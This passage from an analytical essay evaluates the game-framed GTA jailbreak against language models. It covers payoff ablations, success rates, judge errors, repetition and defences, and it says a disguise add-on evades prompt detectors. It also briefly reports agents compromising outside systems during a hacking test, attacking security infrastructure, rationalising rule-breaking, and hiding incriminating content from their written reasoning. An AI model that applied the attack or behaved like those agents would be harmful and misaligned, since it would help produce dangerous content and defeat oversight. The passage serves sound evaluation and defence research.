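The competition is a game with something to win, but it had little effect. Instructing the model to check for hidden files, which involves no game, had four times as much. Mouzouni concludes that the invitation to search matters, not the game. By analogy, GTA's scoring rules might work because they prompt the model to give detail, and the points might be incidental.

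The results for the bonus, the threat and the leaderboard are weak evidence against the role of incentives in GTA, because the tasks were easy enough for an agent to earn the reward honestly. When Mouzouni ran 25 recorded solutions against the real tests, all 25 passed, including two from flagged trials. A promised bonus therefore gave these agents no reason to use the planted file, whereas the prisoners in GTA's game can earn the higher payoffs only by disclosing. With 50 trials per sentence, the study could also miss effects smaller than about 15 percentage points.

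The agents' behaviour was also much milder than a jailbreak. An agent was flagged if it referred to the file, even if it did not cheat, and Mouzouni points out that no stated rule forbade reading the file. The capture-the-flag sentence led to flags in 9% to 13% of trials on o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-4.1 was never flagged in 2,250 trials.

### Wording with the payoffs held fixed

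GTA's ablation compares two prompts with different wording, so it matters how much wording alone can change a model's behaviour. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each copy a persona, a short description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They kept the payoffs the same and varied only the format of this description.

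GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a plain paragraph and 23.0% of the time when it was written as a descriptive list. This difference of 75.2 percentage points is about three times what the game added to role-play in GTA's ablation. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

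Part of this comes from repetition. In a ten-round game, each player reacts to the other's earlier moves, so a small initial difference can grow. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies instead of a copy of itself, the same change of format moved its cooperation by 27 points on average. Small differences could also grow in GTA's attack, where the target sees what it wrote in earlier rounds.

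Ye and colleagues also tested three descriptions of the game itself: standard game-theoretic, moral and risk-based. Cooperation varied across them by 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 3.3 to 9.0 points for the other models. In an earlier audit by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the moral description tended to produce the most cooperation.

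*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalyzes reconstructed figures from earlier work on three models. It compares two stories with the same payoffs, one about business and one about friends sharing something. The friends story raised cooperation by 31 percentage points, after a 30% adjustment intended to make the estimate conservative.

Models may still respond to payoffs, but the 24-point gap is between two differently worded prompts, and in some models wording alone can produce a much larger gap. To attribute the gap to the game's payoffs, Sun and colleagues would have needed a control prompt with similar wording and no payoffs, and ideally several versions of each prompt.

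### Stating the payoffs and changing them

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the payoffs matter. It contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six types of game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two rival countries each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The basic version of each scenario describes the incentives only in words. A second version adds the payoffs as numbers, and a third removes the story and leaves only the game.

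Adding numerical payoffs made the models more self-interested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Choices that maximised the players' combined payoff fell by 10.6 points. With the story removed, the models chose the equilibrium in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

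This is evidence that explicit payoffs can change a model's behaviour while the story stays the same. But the story had already described the incentives, so adding numbers did not change them. The numbers may have made the incentives more prominent, or made the scenario look like a textbook exercise whose expected answer is the equilibrium. A model given GTA's prompt could react to the same cue.

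The effect also varied widely between models. The share of choices that maximised the combined payoff fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Yet GTA's full attack succeeded against GPT-4o on more than 99% of AdvBench requests. This suggests that a model can be highly vulnerable to GTA without reacting much to numerical payoffs in other scenarios, but the evidence is weak because choosing between two policies is a very different task from answering a harmful request.

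Cobben and colleagues also sorted the written reasoning of four models into categories. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was much more common before choices that were bad for the group. A researcher could do the same with DeepSeek-R1, a GTA target that shows its reasoning. If the model rarely mentioned the points before disclosing, the flip conjecture would look less plausible, although written reasoning does not always reflect what causes a model's answer.

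An older study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), varied the payoffs as well as the story. It combined five stories with four games and ran each combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. Two of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting always gives a player the higher payoff, and the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating always does. Comparing them under the same story shows the effect of reversing the incentive.

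GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. It always cooperated in the Prisoner's Delight and usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the story about two friends, it cooperated in every game. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the game, and it often defected even in the Prisoner's Delight. Llama-2 responded to both the story and the game.

These models are long out of date, but the pattern matters for GTA because the same model can follow the payoffs in one story and disregard them in another. Lorè and Heydari also noticed that GPT-4 often mistook other games for a Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that makes this mistake might disclose in a prisoner story even when the payoffs are changed to reward silence, so a test of GTA should check that the model has understood the new payoffs.

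### Reversing the payoffs

An experiment could settle whether the payoffs matter by changing only the points and keeping the prisoners, the interrogator and the request for detail the same. It would need one version in which silence earns more points than disclosure, one with no points, and several in which disclosure earns more by different margins.

The size of the numbers needs some care. When Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties in their Prisoner's Dilemma, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91%, and the largest shifts across the five models were mostly at the small end of the scale, where the penalties included fractions. The experiment should therefore avoid fractions, and it should raise the reward for disclosure while leaving the payoffs for silence alone. These payoffs to player 1 would work:

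| Version | Both disclose | Player 1 alone discloses | Both silent | Player 1 alone is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half stakes | 15 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard stakes | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Double stakes | 60 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Reversed | 10 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

In the standard version, disclosing gains 40 points if the other prisoner is silent and 30 if the other discloses, an average of 35. The average gain is 17.5 at half stakes and 70 at double stakes. The reversed version uses the same four numbers as the standard one, but disclosing loses 35 points on average, and silence is the dominant strategy.

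GTA's ablation allows rough predictions from the flip formula if the points caused the whole rise in success rate from 60% to 84%. In log-odds, the rise is from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the standard stakes add about 1.25. Reversing the payoffs should subtract 1.25 instead, which gives log-odds of about −0.85 and a success rate of 30%. Half stakes should give about 74%, and double stakes about 95%. These figures are only a guide because they treat every request as average.

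If the disguise view is right, the rate should stay about the same in every version, including the one without points, as long as that version matches the others in story length, pressure on the characters and amount of detail requested.

A third possibility is that the model treats the scoring rule as an instruction. A rule that rewards detail indicates that the user wants a detailed answer, and the model may provide one without giving any weight to the points themselves.

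| Version | Flip conjecture | Disguise | Points as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points, but an equal request for detail | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Half stakes | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Standard stakes | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Double stakes | 95% | 84% | 84% |
| Reversed | 30% | 84% | Below 84% |

If the rate stayed at 84% after the reversal, that would be evidence against the flip conjecture, as long as the model had understood the rules. A sharp fall would be evidence against the scenario being purely a disguise, but the model might only be following a rule that now favours silence. The graded stakes distinguish following a rule from responding to an incentive, because raising the prize from 50 to 90 points should strengthen an incentive but leaves an instruction to give detail unchanged.

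A model that was only role-playing the story might also disclose less when the payoffs favor the prisoner who stays silent. Researchers would again need a base model to estimate how much of the drop in disclosure comes from role-play.

The test should exclude the attacker agent, because it pushes for disclosure whatever the payoffs are. Reliably distinguishing 74% from 84% would take around 250 independent first replies per version, five times the number of requests in GTA's ablation. The judge should record refusals, vague answers and detailed answers separately.

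The researchers should also put harmless questions through every version of the game. If higher stakes make harmless answers more detailed but leave the refusal rate for harmful requests unchanged, the points affect how much the model writes but not whether it refuses. If higher stakes also reduce refusals, that would support the flip conjecture.

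## How often the attack succeeds and what the rates measure

GTA nearly always got models released in 2024 and early 2025 to give at least one answer that a judge accepted as a jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception. Repeated attempts and judging errors probably can't explain rates this high, but they make GTA's lead over other attacks hard to interpret. The rates also don't measure whether the answers were correct.

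### The main tests

Sun and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1. The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520 requests), a 50-request subset of AdvBench that leaves out near-duplicates, and StrongREJECT (313 requests), whose creators chose requests that were specific and answerable.

Three judges graded the answers. Two are the GPT-4o judges from the ablation, which check whether an answer is harmful and does what the request asked. The first scores answers out of 5 and the second out of 10, and only a full score counts as a success. The third is Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that labels each answer safe or unsafe.

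Sun and colleagues compared GTA with twelve other attacks, including role-play, persuasion and ciphers. The text-scrambling FlipAttack came closest to GTA overall. The table gives success rates in per cent for the first judge, the second judge and Llama Guard, in that order.

| Model | Request set | GTA | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 99.6 / 99.0 / 100 | 87.1 / 83.3 / 87.5 |
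| GPT-4o | StrongREJECT | 94.9 / 96.5 / 100 | 84.0 / 81.5 / 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AdvBench | 99.4 / 99.6 / 100 | 99.4 / 98.1 / 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | StrongREJECT | 97.1 / 99.4 / 100 | 98.4 / 98.1 / 98.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | AdvBench | 96.0 / 94.4 / 100 | 72.5 / 68.1 / 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | StrongREJECT | 87.5 / 88.8 / 99.0 | 69.3 / 70.0 / 79.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AdvBench | 72.5 / 73.8 / 79.4 | 69.6 / 69.4 / 70.8 |
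| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | StrongREJECT | 57.5 / 61.7 / 77.0 | 51.1 / 54.3 / 65.8 |

GTA clearly leads on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 but has almost no lead on DeepSeek-R1. On Claude, the two attacks are only 15 requests apart out of 520 under the first judge, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that GTA had the highest success rate in every setting, which is nearly true. Seven models, three request sets and three judges make 63 comparisons with FlipAttack, which scores higher than GTA in four and ties in six. All four are under the first judge. One is on DeepSeek-R1 with StrongREJECT, and the other three are on Gemini 2.0, where the largest gap is 89.5% for FlipAttack against 86.6% for GTA.

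GTA leads FlipAttack by 19.2 points on AdvBench, averaged over all models and judges. About two thirds of that lead comes from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5, the two models on which FlipAttack does worst, so the average exaggerates GTA's advantage on most of the other models.

### Cost and failures

Sun and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the total number of model calls by the number of successes. The total includes calls to the target, the attacker agent and the judge, even for requests that never succeed. If 100 requests take 400 calls and 80 of the requests succeed, the result is 5 calls per success.

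GTA needed 5.2 calls per success on AdvBench and 7.5 on StrongREJECT. This is close to the number for attacks that send only one prompt, and less than a tenth of the number for Crescendo, another multi-turn attack. The attacker agent doesn't need to be a strong model. With Llama-3.1 or the small open model Qwen3-8B in that role, GTA succeeded on all 50 requests in the AdvBench subset against GPT-4o mini. With Mistral-7B, the weakest attacker tested, the rate fell to 94% under the first judge and 92% under the second. Translating the requests into Chinese, Japanese, French, Hindi or Russian made almost no difference.

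Sun and colleagues also counted how many of GTA's failures with both GPT-4o judges were refusals and how many were answers with too little detail.

| Model and request set | Refusals | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AdvBench | 128 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, StrongREJECT | 116 | 1 |
| Other six models, AdvBench | 3 | 29 |
| Other six models, StrongREJECT | 14 | 63 |

The other six models refused in only three of 3,120 AdvBench runs. Twelve of the 14 refusals on StrongREJECT came from Llama-3.1. For most of these models, small differences in the success rate therefore reflect how much detail they wrote rather than how cautious they were, and only Claude's rate mainly measures refusal.

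### Tests outside the benchmarks

In 2025, Sun and colleagues also tried the attack on three consumer applications: Huawei's phone assistant Xiaoyi, the DeepSeek website in its reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.5 on the web. They used a fixed prompt and ran three trials on each. They report that GTA jailbroke all three applications, but don't say how many of the nine trials succeeded. The result shows that the attack could work through an ordinary user interface, but gives no useful estimate of how often it does.

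The researchers also tested GTA on popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Each month from January to September 2025, they picked three at random from that month's ten most downloaded language models and ran GTA on the 50-request subset. The average success rate stayed above 86% every month, so GTA also worked on models beyond the seven in the main tests. But because the sample changed every month, the figures can't show whether downloadable models were becoming safer.

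### Reproduction by another group

At least one other group has reproduced GTA's main result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to read papers on 30 jailbreak attacks, write programs that carry out the attacks, and check the programs against the papers. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones, with individual differences ranging from −16 to +20 points.

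A reimplementation of GTA matched the published rate of 100% on GPT-4o, and one of FlipAttack reached 98%, compared with a published 100%. The GTA test used AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge, as the original study did, so it confirms that GTA performs as reported under similar conditions, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes in both studies.

The agents could consult Sun and colleagues' published code. When Fang and colleagues had the agents rebuild GTA from the paper alone, the success rate was 48.6 points lower. The average drop across the five attacks tested this way was 19.8 points, so reproducing GTA depended unusually heavily on the code.

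This matters for the dispute about payoffs because the paper describes the disclosure game and the attacker's strategies but leaves the wording of the role templates to the code. If the payoff structure were enough to produce the effect, a version built from the paper should have come closer to the original. But the agents may have made other mistakes, and Fang and colleagues attribute such gaps in general to low-level implementation details. No one appears to have replicated GTA's full set of results with human graders.

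### What the judges accept

The two GPT-4o judges can disagree completely about an answer, and neither is consistently stricter. In one case, a persuasion attack led GPT-4o mini to give a general account of how hackers break into networks. The first judge gave the answer 5 out of 5, which counts as a success, because it made the crime easier and was not a refusal. The second judge gave it 1 out of 10 because it read as advice on defence and contained no plan. In another case, GTA was used to request a harmful blog post, and the model answered with a strategy for promoting such content. The first judge gave this answer 4 out of 5, which counts as a failure, and the second gave it 10 out of 10.

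More basically, Llama Guard can count nonsense as a successful attack. CipherChat, one of the comparison attacks, has the model reply in code, and Llama-3.1 sometimes produced meaningless strings. Llama Guard marked 99.4% of CipherChat's StrongREJECT results as successes, slightly more than GTA's 99.0%. The GPT-4o judges marked 1.9% and 4.2% of the same CipherChat results as successes. Sun and colleagues noticed the problem and treat Llama Guard's figures as an upper bound.

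GTA's success rates vary much less between judges than those of most other attacks. On GPT-4o, the persuasion attack succeeded on 54.0%, 17.5% or 96.5% of AdvBench requests, depending on the judge, while GTA stayed between 99.0% and 100%. This consistency is a point in GTA's favour, but the first two judges are the same model with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and the third counts too many responses as successes. Sun and colleagues report no comparison between their judges and human graders.

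Later research shows why automatic judges need to be compared with human graders. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people graded 500 answers without knowing how the automatic judges had marked them. Of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that one judge, Granite, had called jailbreaks, the graders found only 14% harmful. The figure was 79% for the HarmBench judge and 88% for answers that both judges had flagged.

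Newer and stronger judges can disagree too. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five models from different companies graded the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, and the other three between 58% and 66%. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of the five judges labeled it harmful. This rule removes many doubtful cases, but when four judges agree, the fifth may still be right.

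Other evidence suggests that automatic judges can work well. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently labelled 700 answers. They agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and three model judges agreed with them about as often, between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time. But high agreement doesn't always mean that a judge is good. If 90% of the answers are obvious failures, a judge that rejects everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

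GTA's format may make judging harder. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on multi-turn jailbreaks. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake far less often, but agreed with people less often overall.

Automated judges can also disagree about fictional text. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests as Sun and colleagues. For DeepInception, an attack that nests fictional scenes, a trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while a Qwen3 judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which was right, but they suggest that some judges score narrative text differently. This could also affect results for GTA, because its prisoner dialogues are narrative.

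The same study reports an even larger disagreement for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a simple rule that checks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. When the researchers read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, and only translated the request back into English.

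### How judging errors distort comparisons

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must measure the same thing and measure it accurately. The second condition can fail even when the same judge scores every attack.

Suppose an attack's true success rate is α. The judge accepts a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. On average, the measured rate will be

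measured rate = t·α + f·(1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two models' answers and still make one model look less safe than the other. In a hypothetical example, the attack's true success rate is 50% on both models. On the first model's answers, the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the second model's answers, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

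The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. A judge might mark FlipAttack's plain answers more accurately than GTA's prisoners' dialogue, or the reverse. Without separate error rates for each attack, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack works better. GTA's 23-point lead over FlipAttack on Llama-3.1 is stronger evidence, because the judge's error rates would have to differ greatly between the two attacks to account for it.

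Chouldechova and colleagues also found problems with the requests themselves. In one widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, 31% to 52% succeeded without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many were harmless questions, such as how to use dating apps. GTA's tests largely avoid this problem. When Sun and colleagues sent the AdvBench requests without the jailbreak, the first judge counted at most 1.35% as successes on any of the seven models, so the models treated almost all of them as requests to refuse.

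### One success in several attempts

GTA succeeds on a request if any of up to five rounds produces an answer that the judge accepts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In one of the quantal-response examples, the model usually gave the safe answer but gave the risky one about 12% of the time. If one risky answer in five independent attempts counts as a success, the success rate is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. That is almost four times the single-attempt rate, although the model's behaviour on each attempt is the same.

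The judge's mistakes also add up over rounds. If the target never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly marks 5% of its answers as harmful, about 23% of requests (1 − 0.95⁵) would count as successes after five rounds.

These examples assume independent attempts, but each of GTA's rounds builds on the earlier ones. Requests also differ in difficulty. If an attack always works on 12% of requests and never on the rest, the success rate after five attempts is still 12%. The judge's mistakes may also be correlated, since a judge that misclassifies one prisoner dialogue may misclassify the next.

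The high rates on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are not simply a result of trying five times. By the formula, an attack needs an average success rate of at least 60% per attempt to reach 99% in five independent attempts, and most of GTA's successful runs ended within two rounds. If the successes were all mistakes by the judge, the judge would have to wrongly accept at least 60% of the answers. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o, although only human review could rule it out.

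Repetition matters more for the comparison on Claude. If GTA's five rounds were independent and equally effective, a success rate of about 23% per round would be enough to produce its overall rate of 72.5%. FlipAttack reached 69.6% in a single attempt and might well have overtaken GTA with five, although extra attempts would add little if Claude refuses the same requests every time. Sun and colleagues did not test this, though their measure of calls per success partly accounts for GTA's extra attempts.

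Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in earlier research. A 2023 comparison on Llama 2 reported success rates of 89% for the Generation Exploitation attack and 31% for a rival. Generation Exploitation's result for each request was chosen from 392 answers, while the rival produced only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

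They then investigated what Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies sampling settings such as temperature, had changed. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% for most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature, because higher temperatures spread the chances of success over more requests. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the others never do, the single-attempt rate is 20%, and trying each request 49 times still succeeds on only 20 of them. If every request has a 20% chance, the single-attempt rate is the same, but trying each one 49 times succeeds on nearly all of them.

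A fair baseline therefore repeats the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this on Llama 2 7B, with 50 attempts per request at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, so much of the success credited to jailbreak methods could have come from repetition.

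GTA would probably pass this test. Under the first judge, the highest success rate for direct AdvBench requests was 1.35%, on DeepSeek-R1. If that figure comes from single attempts, five independent attempts would raise it to at most 7%, far below GTA's 99.4%.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first found that an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%. They then allowed DeepInception five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. DeepInception rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The experiment shows that changing the rules of a comparison can reverse a ranking, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because they changed two things at once for the rewriting attack.

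Varying the attack's own settings is another check. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single success rate is incomplete without the spread across versions of the same attack. Sun and colleagues tested some variation with their rewritten stories, but reported those results only for GPT-4o mini.

### When the judge also steers the attack

Because GTA's judge also determines when the attack stops, the attack in effect searches for answers that this judge scores as successes. Some of those scores will be mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final grade where possible.

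A second judge could remove most of the false successes if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. In the earlier example, a judge with a 5% error rate that steers the attack would produce false successes on 23% of requests over five rounds. If a second judge with the same error rate graded only the accepted answers, false successes would fall to about 1% of all requests. Two GPT-4o judges with different instructions are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. Mistakes by a judge from another company might be less closely related, and having people grade a sample would show how much error remains.

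### Whether the answers are any use

An answer can be harmful in tone, detailed and wrong. The scoring method published with StrongREJECT, which Sun and colleagues did not use, goes further than most in measuring quality. The judge rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings as

score = (1 − r)·(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is how convincing the answer is. An answer with 4 for both gets 6/8 = 0.75. Even here, a confident and detailed answer can get full marks if the judge doesn't notice that it is wrong.

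The accuracy of dangerous instructions is difficult to check directly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get the models to answer. They also reworded school mathematics problems to involve things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training would make it refuse.

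They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If a model normally answers 90% of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model is correct on 60% of the questions it does not refuse, the jailbreak tax is 30/90, or 33%. Refusals do not count towards the tax, so an attack can have both a high success rate and a high tax.

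The loss of accuracy varied widely, even between attacks that got past refusals about equally often. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%. The largest reduction for any attack was 92%.

Like PAIR, GTA uses fictional scenarios and a second model that writes prompts, so it could also greatly reduce the accuracy of the target model's answers. But GTA's second model writes follow-up messages and leaves the original request unchanged, while PAIR can change the request itself. Sun and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether GTA reduces it.

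More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of scientific questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode the text. The attacks without ciphers, which included role-play, reduced accuracy by only single-digit percentages in the models above Haiku.

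These results suggest that a role-play attack like GTA would leave a strong model's knowledge mostly intact. However, accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning. It also fell more for jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt (rank correlation 0.69), and a game with roles, rules and scores adds a lot of text. Zhu and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick the right option. In preliminary experiments on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

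Someone could measure GTA's jailbreak tax with Nikolić and colleagues' method by making harmless mathematics problems the subject of the interrogation. The experiment would also help to separate correct answers from made-up ones. When a model plays a prisoner, its confession can describe something that would never work, and the judge scoring the attack may still count it as a success.

### When attempts are cheap

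Most of these criticisms are about comparing attacks or models, so they matter less to someone who needs only one harmful answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. GTA needs five to eight model calls per success, which makes repetition easy, and an attacker can automate the whole process.

Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times, in the original wording and at an ordinary sampling temperature. A Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for 42%. In the main tests, the same judge had found none when each request was sent once. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely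 without ruling them out, so safety tests should report how the risk grows with the number of attempts.

The sceptics can reply that the attacker still has to recognise the good answer. Software can easily filter out refusals, but finding the one correct procedure among many plausible ones is much harder. A person who could reliably do that might not need the model's help. This reply is weaker when the attacker can test an answer quickly, as with a short program, or when accuracy hardly matters, as with abusive messages or propaganda.

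For a company with many users, even a very low success rate can mean many harmful answers. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a million attempts will produce about a thousand successes. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers can use attacks to prove that a weakness exists without estimating how common it is. GTA's tests on the three consumer applications are evidence of that kind and would have been worth reporting to the companies even if only one of the nine trials had worked.

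## Whether current models and safeguards stop it

A filter can easily spot GTA's unmodified prompts, and the newest models resist jailbreaks much better than the ones Sun and colleagues attacked, so the original attack would probably fail more often today. It is hard to say how much more often, because OpenAI does not mention game framing when it describes its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. The evidence for each kind of safeguard is indirect, and how well each should work depends on which explanation of the attack is right.

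### The detectors in the GTA study

Sun and colleagues ran two small detectors made by Meta, Llama Prompt Guard and Llama Prompt Guard 2, on the scenario and on every message the attacker agent sent before a jailbreak succeeded. Both detected the unmodified attack well, with rates of up to 100%. An optional add-on that disguises the attack's wording made detection much less reliable, while the attack kept succeeding.

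They report no detection rate for harmless games, so the 100% is hard to interpret. If 1,000 people submit a prisoner game and 10 are attackers, a detector that flags every such game catches 100% of the attackers but also blocks 990 students and novelists.

Sun and colleagues did not test output filters, though they suggest that providers could use Llama Guard 3 as one. They did use it as their third judge, and on AdvBench it labelled an answer unsafe for at least 99.8% of the requests on every model except Claude 3.5. A provider that blocked everything Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe would presumably have stopped most of those answers. It might also have blocked a lot of harmless crime fiction, since Llama Guard 3 flagged even meaningless strings.

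### Ranking safety above the game

If the flip conjecture is right, the natural remedy is to train the model to give safety priority over other goals. In GTA's formula, a large enough scenario reward can outweigh any safety loss. A model with strict priorities would follow a different rule:

maximise G(y) subject to q(y) ≥ q₀

Here G is the scenario's reward, q is the safety score and q₀ is the lowest safety score the model accepts. Suppose a refusal has a safety score of 1 and earns no points, a scene in which the prisoners argue without revealing anything useful has a safety score of 0.95 and earns 2 points, and a full confession has a safety score of 0.1 and earns 5 points. If q₀ is 0.9, the model writes the argument. It would do the same if the confession earned 5,000 points, because the confession's safety score would still be below q₀.

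The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates q. If the story leads the model to treat the confession as harmless fiction and score it 0.95, the confession qualifies and also earns the most points. Priority training therefore addresses the incentive but does little when the story makes harmful content look harmless.

OpenAI trains its models on a related ranking called the instruction hierarchy. An application developer's instructions outrank the user's, and third-party text, such as a web page, should not redirect the model at all. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party text, up from 96.23%, so about one eighteenth as many got through.

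But the hierarchy ranks messages rather than goals, and a user who asks for a prisoner dialogue may not be contradicting anything the developer wrote. An attacker who uses the API can also be the developer, and Sun and colleagues used a system prompt as well as a user prompt. In that case, the hierarchy would give the game's rules more authority, and only OpenAI's own policies would outrank them. This weakness may not shrink steadily with each new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

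A test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes closer to testing the flip conjecture, because the model had something to gain by crossing a boundary. OpenAI designed it after agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems. Using the hardest tasks from that hacking test, OpenAI checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried to in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

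This suggests that training can make a model respect a boundary even when crossing it would help with the task. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can notice when they are being tested. The result also concerns the model's own actions, whereas in GTA a fictional character gets the reward and a human might later use the answer to do harm.

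### Reasoning about policy

Mismatched generalisation needs a different remedy, which is to train the model to work out how the developer's written policy applies to each request. A rule against giving instructions for a crime covers a fictional confession that contains real instructions, even if no training example involved prisoners. This check might also help against distraction, since the model would reserve part of its reasoning for safety.

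OpenAI credits this kind of reasoning with helping its models follow policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Yuan and colleagues also used it in supervised training, where the model learned to reason over the policy text before reinforcement learning began.

Strong reasoning alone does not protect a model, since GTA succeeded almost every time against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reports that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in safety to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence.

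OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than the reasoning version of GPT-5.1. The "instant" version, designed for quick replies, did worse than its predecessor. These results fit the idea that reasoning about policy helps, but the models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI traced some of the instant version's errors to the grader.

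Reasoning can also lead a model to the wrong conclusion. Jiang and Tang found that agents used reasoning to justify breaking safety rules, and a model could similarly decide that a confession is acceptable because the prisoner is fictional. Developers can look for such arguments in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming harder. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled what it wrote there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

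### Judging the answer instead of the request

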